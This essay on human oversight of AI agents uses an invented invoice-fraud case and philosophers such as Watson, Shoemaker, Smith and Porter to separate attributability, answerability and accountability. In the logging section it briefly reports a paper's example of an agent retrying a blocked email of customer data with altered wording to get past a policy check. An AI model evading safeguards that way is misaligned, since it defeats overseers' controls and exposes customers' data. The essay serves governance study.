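# Attributability, Answerability and Accountability in the Human Oversight of AI Agents

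## AI agents, their human overseers and three questions about responsibility

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking many actions with little human input between them. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, update records and pay bills. An agent's mistakes can take effect before anyone has looked at them, so the organisations that use agents set up human oversight, meaning arrangements by which people direct, watch, approve, stop or review what an AI system does while it is in use. Official guidance often ties oversight to responsibility. For example, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for companies that deploy agents, has a chapter called "Make humans meaningfully accountable". But philosophers distinguish several meanings of "responsible", and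 it is far from obvious that a log or an approval button delivers responsibility in all of these senses.

### From answering to acting

There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent. A well-known 1995 textbook by Russell and Norvig defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which seems to include a thermostat. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compared seven definitions from computer science and identified four properties that come in degrees: autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (having effects on the world), goal complexity and generality. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, used similar properties as criteria for inclusion. A product had to be able to make at least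 three tool calls on its own from a high-level instruction, and to change things on a computer as well as read them.

Most current agents have a language model at their centre. A plain chatbot also has a model, instructions and perhaps a memory. According to IMDA, an agent adds planning and tools, where a tool is anything the model can use to affect another system, such as a database or a payment service. The model picks a step, the tool carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next step.

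Staufer and colleagues point out that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. A chatbot can draft a payment instruction, but somebody has to read the draft and send the money. That person's decision is an obvious place to start when asking who is responsible for any harm. With an agent, the last human decision may have been made weeks earlier, when someone set the task.

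Several people and organisations have a role in an AI agent's work. The principal sets the agent's task, and the agent acts on the principal's behalf. The provider builds the system, and the deployer puts it to use. The overseer is the person whose job is to approve, monitor or review the agent's actions, and may be a junior employee with no say in how the agent works.

### The main oversight measures

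Logging means recording what the agent did, but a list of actions is often not enough. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that emails customer data to an outsider. The log shows a database query and an email. It omits that a policy check blocked a first email, that the agent retried with altered wording, and that a human approved the second attempt. An auditor therefore cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or evaded them. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 agents and found that 10 offered detailed action traces.

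A sign-off is a recorded human approval of an action or output before it takes effect. IMDA recommends sign-offs for high-stakes or irreversible steps, such as deleting data or making payments, and lets users set an amount above which a purchase needs approval. Some coding agents ask for approval before they edit files or run commands, while some browser agents ask only before they log in or pay.

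A human in the loop must act before each decision takes effect, usually by signing off on it. A human on the loop monitors the agent and may intervene, which requires a way to observe the agent and a way to stop it. In the 2025 index, five agents had a "watch mode" for critical actions, and 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent at once. How much a person can achieve by watching a fast agent in real time is disputed.

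People can also set rules in advance that restrict the agent's tools, cap its spending, or list when it must hand a case to a person. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Checking each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, so the head of the group writes down rules, values and conditions for escalation, then inspects the logs and revises the rules.

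### An invented case: the invoice agent

In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI agent to pay 600 supplier invoices a day. A clerk must approve the 60 largest before the agent pays them. The clerk approves a payment of 48,000 euros that goes to a fraudster. The log is complete and shows that the clerk approved the payment after nine seconds.

As designed, the rule sent a large invoice to a human, the human signed it, and the system recorded the signature. The question of who was responsible could mean at least three different things.

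One question is whose conduct this was. The clerk approved the invoice, but the agent put it forward, and someone in management decided that one person was enough to check 60 invoices. Philosophers call conduct attributable to someone when it expresses that person's character, values or commitments. An approval clicked through in nine seconds may express very little of the clerk's.

Another question is who has to justify the payment if someone challenges it. The clerk may be able to give reasons for approving it. Only a manager can explain why the number is 60, and perhaps nobody at the company can say why the agent treated this invoice as genuine. Answerability means being open to such a demand for reasons.

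Accountability, as philosophers use the term, concerns who may be blamed or made to pay. Someone can have to pay without being to blame. The company will probably have to cover the loss whoever was at fault, but disciplining the clerk requires showing that the clerk did something wrong.

The philosopher Gary Watson separated attributability from accountability in the 1990s, and David Shoemaker later added answerability as a third kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. Some philosophers reject the division and hold that once conduct is attributable to a person in the right way, nothing more is needed for blame.

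The case deliberately leaves open whether the invoice had visible signs of fraud and whether the clerk had the means to check it. At nine seconds each, 60 approvals take nine minutes, and it matters whether the company allowed the clerk nine minutes for the job or a whole morning.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility, in the sense of being open to praise or blame. The person must have had enough control over the action and known enough about it. Philosophers normally take the two conditions together to be sufficient.

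On an influential account by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people have the control that matters for responsibility when they act from their own decision-making process and that process responds to reasons. They need not have been able to do otherwise, though many have thought that control requires this. Someone under hypnosis lacks this control because they would behave the same way whatever reasons there were against it. The clerk presumably has it, at least in principle, because there is a reject button and a glaring reason to press it would probably have had some effect. The answer is less clear if the screen gives no reasons either way, or if the clerk has learned to click without reading.

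On knowledge, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) discusses a case in which John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. To blame John, we would normally want him to have been aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might follow, and that he had an alternative. Philosophers dispute each of these requirements, and many hold that it is enough if he could reasonably have foreseen the result. If John mistook the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, but he may lose it if, for example, he had earlier ignored a warning sign above the button. Most philosophers think that ignorance does not fully excuse a person who is to blame for being ignorant.

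Not knowing about the fraud does not by itself excuse the clerk, because the ignorance may be culpable if the clerk skipped a check that would have revealed it. If the company set a pace that ruled out the check, the question of responsibility shifts to whoever set the pace, and the same two conditions apply to that person.

### Matthias and the responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued from these conditions that no human is responsible for some of the harms done by machines. With ordinary machines, he observed, responsibility follows control. An operator who follows the manual can predict what the machine will do and accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. Occasionally nobody is, as when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals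 taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle drops into a hole. Such a case is treated as an accident, and society bears the loss.

Now suppose the vehicle learns by storing images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was, and uses these records to steer. It falls into a hole again, although the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and that the fatal decision rested partly on data the vehicle gathered on Mars. Matthias made the same argument about an office elevator that adapts to traffic and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour. Its makers cannot predict what it will do in a given situation, and because it learns by trial and error, it cannot learn without making some errors. Nobody has enough control over such actions to take responsibility for them, so it would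 be unjust to hold anyone responsible. This is the responsibility gap, in which an AI system causes harm and no human meets the conditions for being responsible for it.

Matthias considered human oversight as a remedy but argued that it does not always work. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. An expert could check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but if such experts were available, he wrote, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". He added that supervision is also impossible when the machine has better information than its operator or works too fast to control.

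This argument does not fully hold for the invoice agent. Partial supervision is possible and common. A company can employ a clerk to check a tenth of the payments and still save a lot of work. The argument about learning also applies only partly, because the language model inside an agent usually stays fixed while the agent works, even if its memory grows. The concerns about opacity and speed still apply.

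*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, raises the more basic objection that responsibility does not require control over the harmful event itself. For example, a driver who knows they have epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver has no control at the moment of the crash, but we still hold them responsible because they knew of the risk, could weigh it, and chose to drive. People who deploy autonomous systems are in a similar position when they know, or should know, what kinds of accident can happen. The chapter concedes that a responsibility gap may remain where the harm was unforeseeable. Matthias himself granted in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive elevators without a proper warning.

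I think the objection succeeds for the invoice case.

False invoices are an old trick, so the company could foresee this kind of loss, if not this particular one. The case looks closer to what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which several people contributed and it is hard to say how much each is responsible for. The chapter's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987 after a string of failures by crew and designers, leaving too many people who might be held responsible.

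Matthias's notion of responsibility also covers two things. He wrote that a responsible person should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or is rightly subject to reactions such as resentment and praise. The first is close to answerability and the second to accountability. Lack of control is a strong reason not to blame someone but a weaker reason not to ask them for an explanation, since the building's owners can explain why they installed a learning elevator even if nobody could have predicted the half hour on the 34th floor.

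### The same words in engineering and law

Engineers and lawyers also use "attribution" and "accountability" in other senses. For Nian and colleagues, accountability means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. Attributing responsibility means tracing the chain from the user through the agent to the tools and services it called, and the "responsible" item at the end may be a piece of software. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of agents, presents "causal attribution" from recorded conduct as a source of evidence for judgements of culpability. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes an even less demanding definition, in which accountability ensures that an entity's actions can be traced uniquely to that entity. The invoice case meets that definition because the log ties the approval to the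 clerk, but this doesn't settle whether anyone may fairly blame the clerk.

In law, attribution determines whose act something counts as. The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) from UNCITRAL, the United Nations trade law body, attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties to the contract have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome alone is not a reason to deny attribution. The rule does not require a finding about anyone's character or fault, and other law determines the legal consequences.

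From here on, the words have these meanings:

| Term | Meaning | What it asks about the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | Finding which person or component brought an event about | Which steps led to the payment, and who or what took them? |
| Attributability | Conduct expresses someone's own character, values or commitments | Whose conduct was the payment? |
| Answerability | Being open to a demand for the reasons that justify one's conduct | Who has to give reasons for it? |
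| Accountability | Being open to blame or sanction for violating a demand that others may make | Whom may others blame or sanction? |
| Public accountability | A duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences | Before which body must the company explain itself? |

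## Attributability: whose conduct it is

The company can establish within minutes that the clerk's click released the 48,000 euros. That is causal attribution, but philosophers also use "attributable" in a narrower sense, for conduct that reveals something about the person. If someone talks through the second act of a play, it seems fair to conclude that they are inconsiderate, because the talking shows how little they care about the rest of the audience. The talking is therefore attributable to them in this narrower sense. A sneeze can also disturb the audience, but it isn't attributable in this sense because it doesn't show that the person is inconsiderate.

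### Watson's two faces

Gary Watson drew the distinction in a 1996 essay, "Two Faces of Responsibility", in reply to a criticism by Susan Wolf. Watson had earlier defended a view on which people are responsible for behaviour that comes from their own values, but not for what they do under hypnosis or compulsion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolf thought this view made responsibility superficial. One of her examples is JoJo, the son of an evil dictator, who grows up to be the same kind of tyrant. JoJo's cruelty comes from values he is content with. But his upbringing has left him unable to see what is wrong with them, and Wolf argued that it may be unfair to hold him responsible.

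Watson replied that there are two kinds of responsibility, attributability and accountability. Calling JoJo cruel attributes his conduct to him as a reflection of what he values. The description is true however he acquired those values, and it is more than a superficial fact about him. Accountability concerns whether others may also make demands of JoJo and penalise him for ignoring them. Here fairness matters, and his upbringing may count in his favour.

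Watson described the link between a person and their conduct as "not (just) causal but executive and expressive", in a passage quoted in The Fourth Heaven's *Graduate 108* (2008), a philosophy student's notes on Watson's essay. When people act on ends they have adopted, they show what they stand for. Sneezing has no such link to the person. Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, points out that a person with a sneezing fit can explain that sneezing evolved to ward off pathogens. That is a real benefit, but the person wasn't sneezing in order to get it.

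Watson also discussed a more ordinary example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A colleague borrows a book and fails to return it, and others call this shoddy. Carlsson explains in *Shame and Attributability* that Watson counted that remark as a kind of blame, although the speaker need not think the colleague deserves any penalty. The fault need not be moral either. Someone who gives up a risky career they believe in for a dull, secure one may have acted in a cowardly way without wronging anybody.

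For Watson, lack of control matters to attributability only when it shows that the conduct was not really the person's own, as under hypnosis.

### Shoemaker's two cases

Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that attributability is distinct from being open to a demand for reasons. He supported this with two cases in which something belongs to a person's character even though it would be pointless to ask the person to justify it.

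One example is irrationality, as when a man is afraid of spiders but sincerely believes that they are harmless. Others can ask him to justify either attitude. But the irrationality consists in having both at once, and he has no reasons for that, since nobody decides that it would be good to hold conflicting attitudes. Yet people criticise each other for being irrational, and the criticism seems to be about the person.

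The other case is the mother of a serial killer who judges her son to be worthless but goes on loving him. According to Shoemaker, commitments this deep "float free" of the reasons people usually give for their attitudes. Asking her to justify her love would achieve nothing, because she has no reasons to give. Still, the love is part of who she is and explains much of what she does.

Shoemaker's criterion of attributability follows from these cases. A feature is attributable to someone if it goes "to the heart of one's actual motivations" and helps explain their motives and attitudes in matters such as morality. The person need not endorse it, or even be aware of it.

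He developed the account in his 2015 book *Responsibility from the Margins*, which Talbert (2016) reviewed under the same title. In the book, a person's character consists of their evaluative commitments and their cares, and the fitting responses to it are admiration and disdain. A very young child may not yet have a character in this sense, but a psychopath does. Others can disdain the psychopath's cruelty even if the psychopath has great trouble seeing other people's interests as reasons.

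### Smith's replies

Smith (2012) replied to Shoemaker in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, which shares its main title with his paper. She holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, so she had to show that his cases either involve answerability or do not involve responsibility, and she tried both approaches.

Smith first replies that the cases do rest on judgments. The man who fears spiders is answerable for his fear and for his belief, and has nothing further to answer for. She compares this with racism. If someone is responsible for feeling contempt for people of other races and for refusing to hire them, it makes little sense to ask whether that person is also responsible for being racist. Smith concedes in a footnote that the comparison is imperfect, because contempt is objectionable by itself, whereas the fear and the belief are objectionable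 only in combination. She suggests that either the fear or the belief must be mistaken, even if nobody knows which.

Smith asks us to imagine that the mother gave her son up for adoption at birth and never saw him again. She would presumably not feel this unshakeable love, and neither, probably, would a mother whose son had never shown her any kindness. The love depends on a shared history, and Smith thinks that history gives the mother reasons for her love, even if other reasons outweigh them. Shoemaker had already replied that the history probably only explains the love, much as evolution explains a sneeze. Smith admits she sees no way to settle the matter with examples.

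Smith's second reply does not depend on the mother. Even if some features meet Shoemaker's criterion without answerability, she denies that this amounts to responsibility, because the criterion is too broad. Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) deeply affects a person's motives and relationships, and other people take it into account when deciding how to deal with that person. So it appears to meet the criterion, but most people don't think anyone is responsible for having OCD. They also withdraw their criticisms when they learn of it. In Smith's example, someone calls Joe a coward for not visiting a friend in hospital, then takes it back after hearing that Joe has severe OCD. If "coward" merely described what explains Joe's behaviour, there would be no reason to take it back.

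This works well against the 2011 criterion, which requires only that a feature explain someone's attitudes and behaviour in the right areas of life, but less well against the later version. As Talbert reports, Shoemaker's book excludes behaviour that is merely compulsive and does not indicate what the person cares about. It still includes some disorders, such as scrupulosity, an obsession with moral purity that sufferers may regard as part of who they are. Smith's own view faces a version of the problem, because a person with OCD seems to judge that doorknobs are dangerous and so might be answerable for fearing them. She calls this a serious concern and sketches the reply that such fears do not connect with a person's judgments in the required way.

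Like Smith, Levy (2005) doubts that attributability is a form of responsibility. In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, he argues that a person can be bad without being to blame for it. His example is Phineas Gage, who was sober and hardworking until an explosion sent an iron rod through his skull, then became dissolute and antisocial. Levy thinks Gage was disagreeable but not blameworthy. Luvisotto, in *Two faces of responsibility for beliefs*, argues instead that attributability is genuine responsibility and that philosophers have neglected it.

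For human oversight, whether the approval shows carelessness matters more than whether such carelessness counts as a form of responsibility. A company deciding whether to keep the clerk in the job will want to know about the carelessness either way.

### Nine seconds and a quota

Suppose first that the company gives the clerk four hours for the 60 invoices, or four minutes each. The clerk spends nine seconds on each one and the rest of the morning on a phone. The approvals then show that the clerk thinks the check is not worth doing or doesn't much mind if the company loses money, and it seems right to call the work shoddy.

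Now suppose the company allows nine minutes in all. A careful clerk who does the job as instructed will also take about nine seconds per invoice, so the speed mostly reflects the quota and no longer distinguishes a careful clerk from a careless one.

Even under the quota, some of the clerk's conduct could express something about the clerk that the nine seconds do not. The clerk might approve familiar suppliers in five seconds and save a minute for a firm that has never billed the company before. The clerk might have told a manager that the pace was impossible, or might have been glad of the excuse to rush.

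Whether the approval was typical also matters. On Shoemaker's account, as Talbert describes it, someone can act on a whim that shows a lack of regard for others but nothing about their own character. If a clerk normally spends three minutes on an invoice, rushing one on a bad afternoon shows less about their character than rushing every invoice for a year would.

Even if the clerk simply didn't notice the false bank details, the lapse may still be attributable to the clerk. Carlsson holds that inattention can be attributable to people even when they seem to lack control over it, because what they overlook often reveals what they care about. Smith likewise counts patterns of awareness and many unintentional omissions as reflections of a person's judgments. A friend who keeps forgetting your birthday hasn't chosen to forget it, but you may still take it as a sign of how much they care. But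 a lapse is closer to the sneeze if it results from how attention works, whatever the clerk values, as may happen when the clerk has seen a thousand genuine invoices in a row.

Even if the approval expresses little about the clerk, blaming the clerk may still be justified. In *Responsibility and the shallow self*, Reis-Dennis (2017) argues that anger and resentment can be justified when an action reveals nothing significant about the person's deeper self.

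Somebody also chose the quota. A manager who allows nine minutes for 60 large payments, knowing this rules out a real check, has put saving on wages ahead of preventing fraud. That decision expresses the manager's priorities much more clearly than any single click expresses the clerk's.

### The people who decided to delegate

Porter's doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021), gives a general argument for looking beyond the person nearest the harm. Porter accepts that humans sometimes lack enough control or knowledge when an autonomous system causes harm, but denies that this leaves a responsibility gap.

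Porter's argument starts from a drunk driver, who is responsible for a crash for much the same reason as the driver with epilepsy. Responsibility traces back to earlier choices, in this case to drink and then to drive. Porter thinks something similar happens when people hand a task to an autonomous system, because giving up control is part of delegating. A boss who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting no longer controls which room the assistant picks.

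Using an autonomous system is delegation in this sense, because the system takes over work that would require a human to make decisions. Its makers leave part of its behaviour open, and the system determines that part during operation. Using a washing machine is not delegation, because its makers specify in advance what it will do and its owner selects the temperature and spin cycle.

Porter then identifies three features of delegation: someone starts the task, the system takes a human's place in carrying it out, and someone authorises it to do so. Starting the task is not enough by itself to make someone responsible for the consequences. A person who sets up a cricket match, for example, is not responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious. But Porter argues that when a system acts in people's place and with their authority, the consequences are as attributable to them as if they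 had acted personally, whether or not they foresaw the harm.

The people she has in mind make decisions at three levels. Engineers set the limits on the system's behaviour, regulators approve it, and someone deploys it. She restricts responsibility to those who make the final decision at each level, so that it does not extend to everyone who was involved with the product, and allows that some bear more of it than others. The person who deploys the system may be a manager who authorises its use as a policy, rather than the employee who switches it on.

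In the invoice case, that principle points to the manager, most directly for the 540 payments a day that no human approves. For the other 60, the company has split the decision between the agent and the clerk. The clerk did not decide to use the agent. But the clerk is a person who can act well or badly in the role, and Porter accepts that human delegates sometimes share responsibility with those who delegate to them.

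One of Porter's examples is a harder test than invoice fraud, which is easy to foresee. David manages a care home and brings in robots that help elderly residents to stand. The developers worked with gerontologists and physical therapists to make the robots safe, and each robot adapts to the person it lifts. Tom, a resident, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, the combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, and it wrenches Tom's shoulders and wrists. On Porter's principle, the injury is attributable to David, as well as to the regulators and engineers who made the final decisions at their levels.

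Tom's injury doesn't seem attributable to David in Watson's sense. David's decision to use the robots expresses something about him, perhaps his concern for residents and for staff with bad backs, but the injury doesn't. Treating the injury as if David had caused it personally doesn't help, because people can personally cause harms that reveal nothing about them. For example, a careful nurse might lift Tom in the normal way and injure a shoulder that nobody knew was weak. Porter herself says it is difficult to call someone the author of an outcome they didn't know they were bringing about, such as poisoning a household by pumping water from a well. She gets round this by appealing to the earlier decision. That works for the drunk driver, who took lightly the risk that led to the crash, but David took no comparable risk lightly.

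This is because Porter uses "attributability" in a broader sense, which she takes from T. M. Scanlon and Smith. For her, a harm is attributable to people if others may ask them to justify it and judge them on their answers. She notes that this includes what Shoemaker calls answerability. Her conclusion about David is much more plausible in this broader sense. It is reasonable to ask him why he brought in the robots and what he knew about their faults, even if his answers are good. But that is a claim about answerability, and it leaves open whether the injury expresses anything about David.

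The fraudulent payment is closer to the drunk driver's crash. If the manager knew that nine minutes was too short for a proper check, the loss came from the risk the manager chose to take, and it reflects the manager's priorities even though the manager never saw the invoice. If the manager instead had good reason to believe that the agent screened out false invoices before they reached the clerk, the case would be closer to David's.

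Porter suggests that the people who make these decisions could have a duty to sign them and document how they reached them. In the invoice case, that would mean recording who set the quota and why, in addition to keeping the log, where only the clerk's name appears.

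## Answerability: who can be asked for reasons

The manager who allowed nine minutes for 60 invoices presumably had reasons for choosing that figure, and other people can ask what they were. Nobody can sensibly ask the manager to justify being tall. Smith, whose view grew out of T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, thinks this difference marks the limits of moral responsibility. On this view, people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgments about reasons, because others can ask them to justify it. As Smith reads his 2008 book *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon no longer thinks that moral criticism contains an implicit demand for justification, though Smith still does.

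### Explaining and justifying

Smith points out that "Why are you so short?" could at most be a request for an explanation. A short person might mention their parents' height, but they could not defend being short, because they never took anything to be a reason for it.

"Why did you approve this invoice?" can be a request for an explanation or for a justification. "It was nearly lunchtime" may explain the approval but doesn't justify it. "This supplier has billed us the same amount every month for two years" is an attempt to justify it. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, similarly contrasts answering for something with giving evidence about it. An eyewitness gives a detached report of what happened, whereas a person who answers for their conduct says what good they saw in it.

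A person can be answerable for something without being at fault. The clerk is as answerable for the 59 sound approvals as for the bad one. On Smith's view, criticism is appropriate only if the conduct also violates a moral norm. Hubbs adds that asking "Why?" differs from blaming, because blame is a judgment and "Why?" is a question, even if people sometimes ask it to find grounds for blame.

People can also be answerable for things they never thought about. Smith requires only that they had reasons they can fairly be expected to defend, even if they have since forgotten them. Someone who sincerely believes in racial equality may still treat a person's race as a reason not to trust them, and it makes sense to ask for a justification of that distrust. Similarly, a clerk who approves familiar suppliers out of habit is answerable if the habit reflects a view that familiar suppliers are safe.

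The reasons people give afterwards may not be the ones they acted on. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people often construct justifications for their moral attitudes after the fact. Smith replies that a quick reaction can still contain a judgment, though she doubts that the existing experiments settle the matter. Even if she is right, a clerk who defends the approval a week later may sincerely offer sensible reasons that had nothing to do with why they gave it.

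Whether we can ask someone for reasons also depends on how the question describes what they did. Hubbs uses the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's case of a man who unknowingly pumps poisoned water into a house. If we ask him why he is moving the lever, he can say that he is supplying the house with water. We can't properly ask him to justify pumping poison, because he didn't know he was doing it, but depending on the circumstances, we may be able to ask him to justify his ignorance. For the same reason, "Why did you pay a fraudster?" is the wrong question to ask the clerk. "Why did you approve this invoice?" is a fair one, and so is "Why didn't you check the bank details?" if the clerk could have checked them.

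### Open to the question, obliged to answer, able to answer

A company that calls its clerk answerable for large payments may mean that it makes sense to ask the clerk to justify them. It may mean that the clerk owes an answer to someone with standing (a position that entitles them to demand one). Or it may mean that the clerk will be able to give an answer when asked. A person can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others, though discussions of oversight often treat them as the same.

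Suppose the clerk secretly enjoys rejecting one supplier's invoices, although every rejection is correct. The enjoyment reflects a judgment about the supplier, so on Smith's view the clerk is open to a demand to justify it. She says people are open to such demands "in principle" because there may be nobody in a position to make them. Nobody seems to be in that position here, since the grudge has never affected the clerk's work. The clerk may also be unable to say what the grudge is about.

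A new finance director may owe an answer without meeting the other two conditions. The board wants to know why the company allowed nine minutes. The director joined last week, had no part in the decision and can find no notes on it. The quota does not reflect the director's judgment, so on Smith's view the director is not morally responsible for it. But the director's job includes answering the board's questions about payments. The director owes this answer on the company's behalf and not for any personal conduct. A company that names one person as answerable for an AI system may have secured only this kind of answerability.

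The assistant who took the minutes when the managers set the quota can recite the managers' reasons better than they can. But the assistant did not make the decision, so nobody can demand that the assistant defend it. Like Kiener's eyewitness, the assistant may at most have to report what the managers said.

The clerk with nine seconds per invoice owes the manager an answer but may have little to say. If the screen showed only a name and an amount, the clerk had almost nothing to base a judgment on. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) notes that a record can identify who signed without explaining why, and that an approver may be unable to question a recommendation. It defines "authorisation with answerability" as the ability to connect a commitment to an identifiable authority, reasons that others can inspect, effective intervention and a forum entitled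 to demand an account. This is a sensible goal for an organisation, but it combines the right to demand an answer with the means of giving one. The clerk's case shows that a company can have the right without the means.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who cannot give reasons can properly be asked for them. Shoemaker's case of the killer's mother rests on the view that they cannot, because asking would be pointless. Hubbs replies that a demand for reasons can have two purposes. One is to learn the person's reasons, which fails if there are none. The other is to get the person to defend or disavow the action. A petty thief who says "I just felt like it" has given no justification, but he accepts that the question is fair, and he can still admit that the theft was wrong.

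Hubbs's reply seems right about the thief, and it means that a clerk who approved the invoice for no reason can still be asked why. Admitting that there was no reason may satisfy a manager who wants the clerk to own up, but it doesn't help anyone find out how the false invoice got through.

### The power to ask

A little over a century ago, the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld analysed legal relations as pairs of corresponding positions, one held by each party. *The Hohfeldian Analysis of Legal and Moral Relationships* sets out four pairs and applies them to morality as well as law. A claim-right corresponds to a duty, a liberty to the absence of a claim-right (a "no-right"), a power to a liability, and an immunity to a disability. A power is the ability to change someone's rights or duties, as when an employer assigns a task. A liability here is exposure to such a change and has nothing to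 do with blame or compensation.

Baum and colleagues, following Kiener, describe answerability as a liability of this kind. Certain other people hold the corresponding power to oblige the answerable person to respond. Before anyone asks about the payment, the manager has this power and the clerk has the liability. When the manager asks, the clerk acquires a duty to respond and the manager acquires a claim-right to the response. A stranger who reads about the fraud may also be at liberty to ask the clerk about it, but asking creates no duty to respond. In Hohfeld's terms, the stranger has a disability and the clerk has an immunity.

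An answer can be due even when nobody is able to give it. In Baum and colleagues' example, a secretary agent keeps declining a student's requests for supervision, and the head of the research group may be unable to reconstruct what the agent took into account. They hold that the student is still entitled to an answer, because the entitlement comes from the head's role and the interests that role is supposed to protect. They add that the student can use this entitlement only if the deployment recognises the student's standing and makes the agent's record available.

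Several people can be answerable for the same thing at once. Kiener holds that a person is either answerable or not, and that sharing answerability with others does not make anyone less answerable. The size of a person's contribution can affect how strong their duty to answer is and whom it makes sense to ask first. So the company can question the manager about the quota without excusing the clerk, and the clerk cannot refuse to answer on the grounds that the manager's part was larger.

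Who can ask for reasons depends on the relationship. Duff (2018), in *Responsibility and Reciprocity*, holds that people are responsible for something, to someone with standing, under the norms of a particular practice. If Duff fails to meet a friend for a drink without good reason, he answers to the friend and perhaps to their wider circle. He can tell a stranger who criticizes him that it is none of her business. Duff notes that Scanlon takes a wider view, in which the relationship that makes moral blame legitimate holds among all rational beings.

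Duff also thinks that those who call others to answer must treat them with respect, listen seriously and be ready to answer in return. In the invoice case, this would rule out a meeting at which the manager questions the clerk about the nine seconds but refuses to discuss the quota. The manager would also need some idea of what a good answer would be. If no answer could satisfy the manager, the meeting is closer to a reprimand than to a request for reasons.

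### What people affected by a decision are owed

Companies often design approval records for managers and auditors. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) argues that reasons are also owed to the people a decision affects. He calls them "responsibility patients", because a patient is acted upon, while an agent acts.

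Coeckelbergh starts from the usual case for making AI systems explainable, which rests on the knowledge condition for responsibility. Aristotle lists the instrument a person is using among the things they may be ignorant of. A judge who relies on an AI system's estimate that a defendant will reoffend, without knowing how the system reached it, is ignorant in this way. Coeckelbergh accepts this argument but thinks it leaves out the person affected by the decision. The judge also fails the defendant, who can rightly ask why the sentence is so long. A banker who cannot say why the system recommended refusing a loan fails the applicant in the same way. If the affected person cannot ask, others may ask for them.

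Coeckelbergh assumes, without arguing for it here, that AI systems cannot themselves be responsible. For him, an explanation from the system matters because it helps a human to answer for the decision. A paragraph from the invoice agent on why an invoice looked genuine may be useful, but somebody at the company still has to decide whether it gives a good reason and defend it.

This makes explainability easier in one respect. Coeckelbergh cites research showing that when people explain things to each other, they neither give nor expect complete causal histories, but select what the other person wants to know. He concludes that we probably shouldn't ask more of people who use AI than we ask of anyone else, and that developers should find out from those affected which explanations they need. Similarly, *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* holds that asking an executive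 to reconstruct every operation of a model would not be feasible, and would not necessarily be informative.

Much of the debate about human oversight concerns whether the judge, doctor or recruiter still exercises sound judgment when using AI. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that it matters just as much whether the person subject to the decision has the opportunity to understand, question and reshape it. An overseer could think carefully about every case and still leave that person with nobody to ask for reasons.

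Suppose the fraudster copied a real supplier's invoice and changed the bank details, so the real supplier is still waiting for 48,000 euros. By Coeckelbergh's argument, the company owes this supplier more than an internal inquiry. That doesn't mean the clerk personally owes the supplier an answer, because the supplier deals with the company, which can choose who speaks for it.

But being affected doesn't seem to be enough for standing. If the clerk had caught the false invoice, the fraudster would have been affected but would hardly have been entitled to the company's reasons. Being affected isn't necessary either, since an outside auditor can demand an answer without having lost anything. Baum and colleagues avoid the fraudster problem by tying standing to the interests that the answerable person's role is meant to protect. The supplier probably qualifies on that test, because checking bank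 details is partly meant to ensure that the right firm gets paid.

Coeckelbergh also asks whether society should allow automation so fast that people always ask "Why?" too late, as in high-frequency trading. In the invoice case, the question came too late in one sense, because the money had gone. But the supplier can still learn something from a later answer, if somebody had reasons to give.

### Ways of replying

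Baum and colleagues list several ways someone can respond to a legitimate demand for reasons. The table adds examples from the invoice case to their list.

| Reply | What the person claims | How the clerk might put it |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The conduct was not faulty | "I rang the supplier on the number in our records, and they confirmed the new account." |
| Excuse | The conduct was faulty, but it would be unfair to blame me | "I missed the changed account number, but my screen didn't show the old one." |
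| Denial | My conduct did not cause this | "Somebody else used my login." |
| Exemption | My role did not require me to guard against this | "I check the amounts. The treasury team checks the bank details." |
| Acknowledgement or apology | None of the other replies is available | "I didn't look at it properly, and I'm sorry." |

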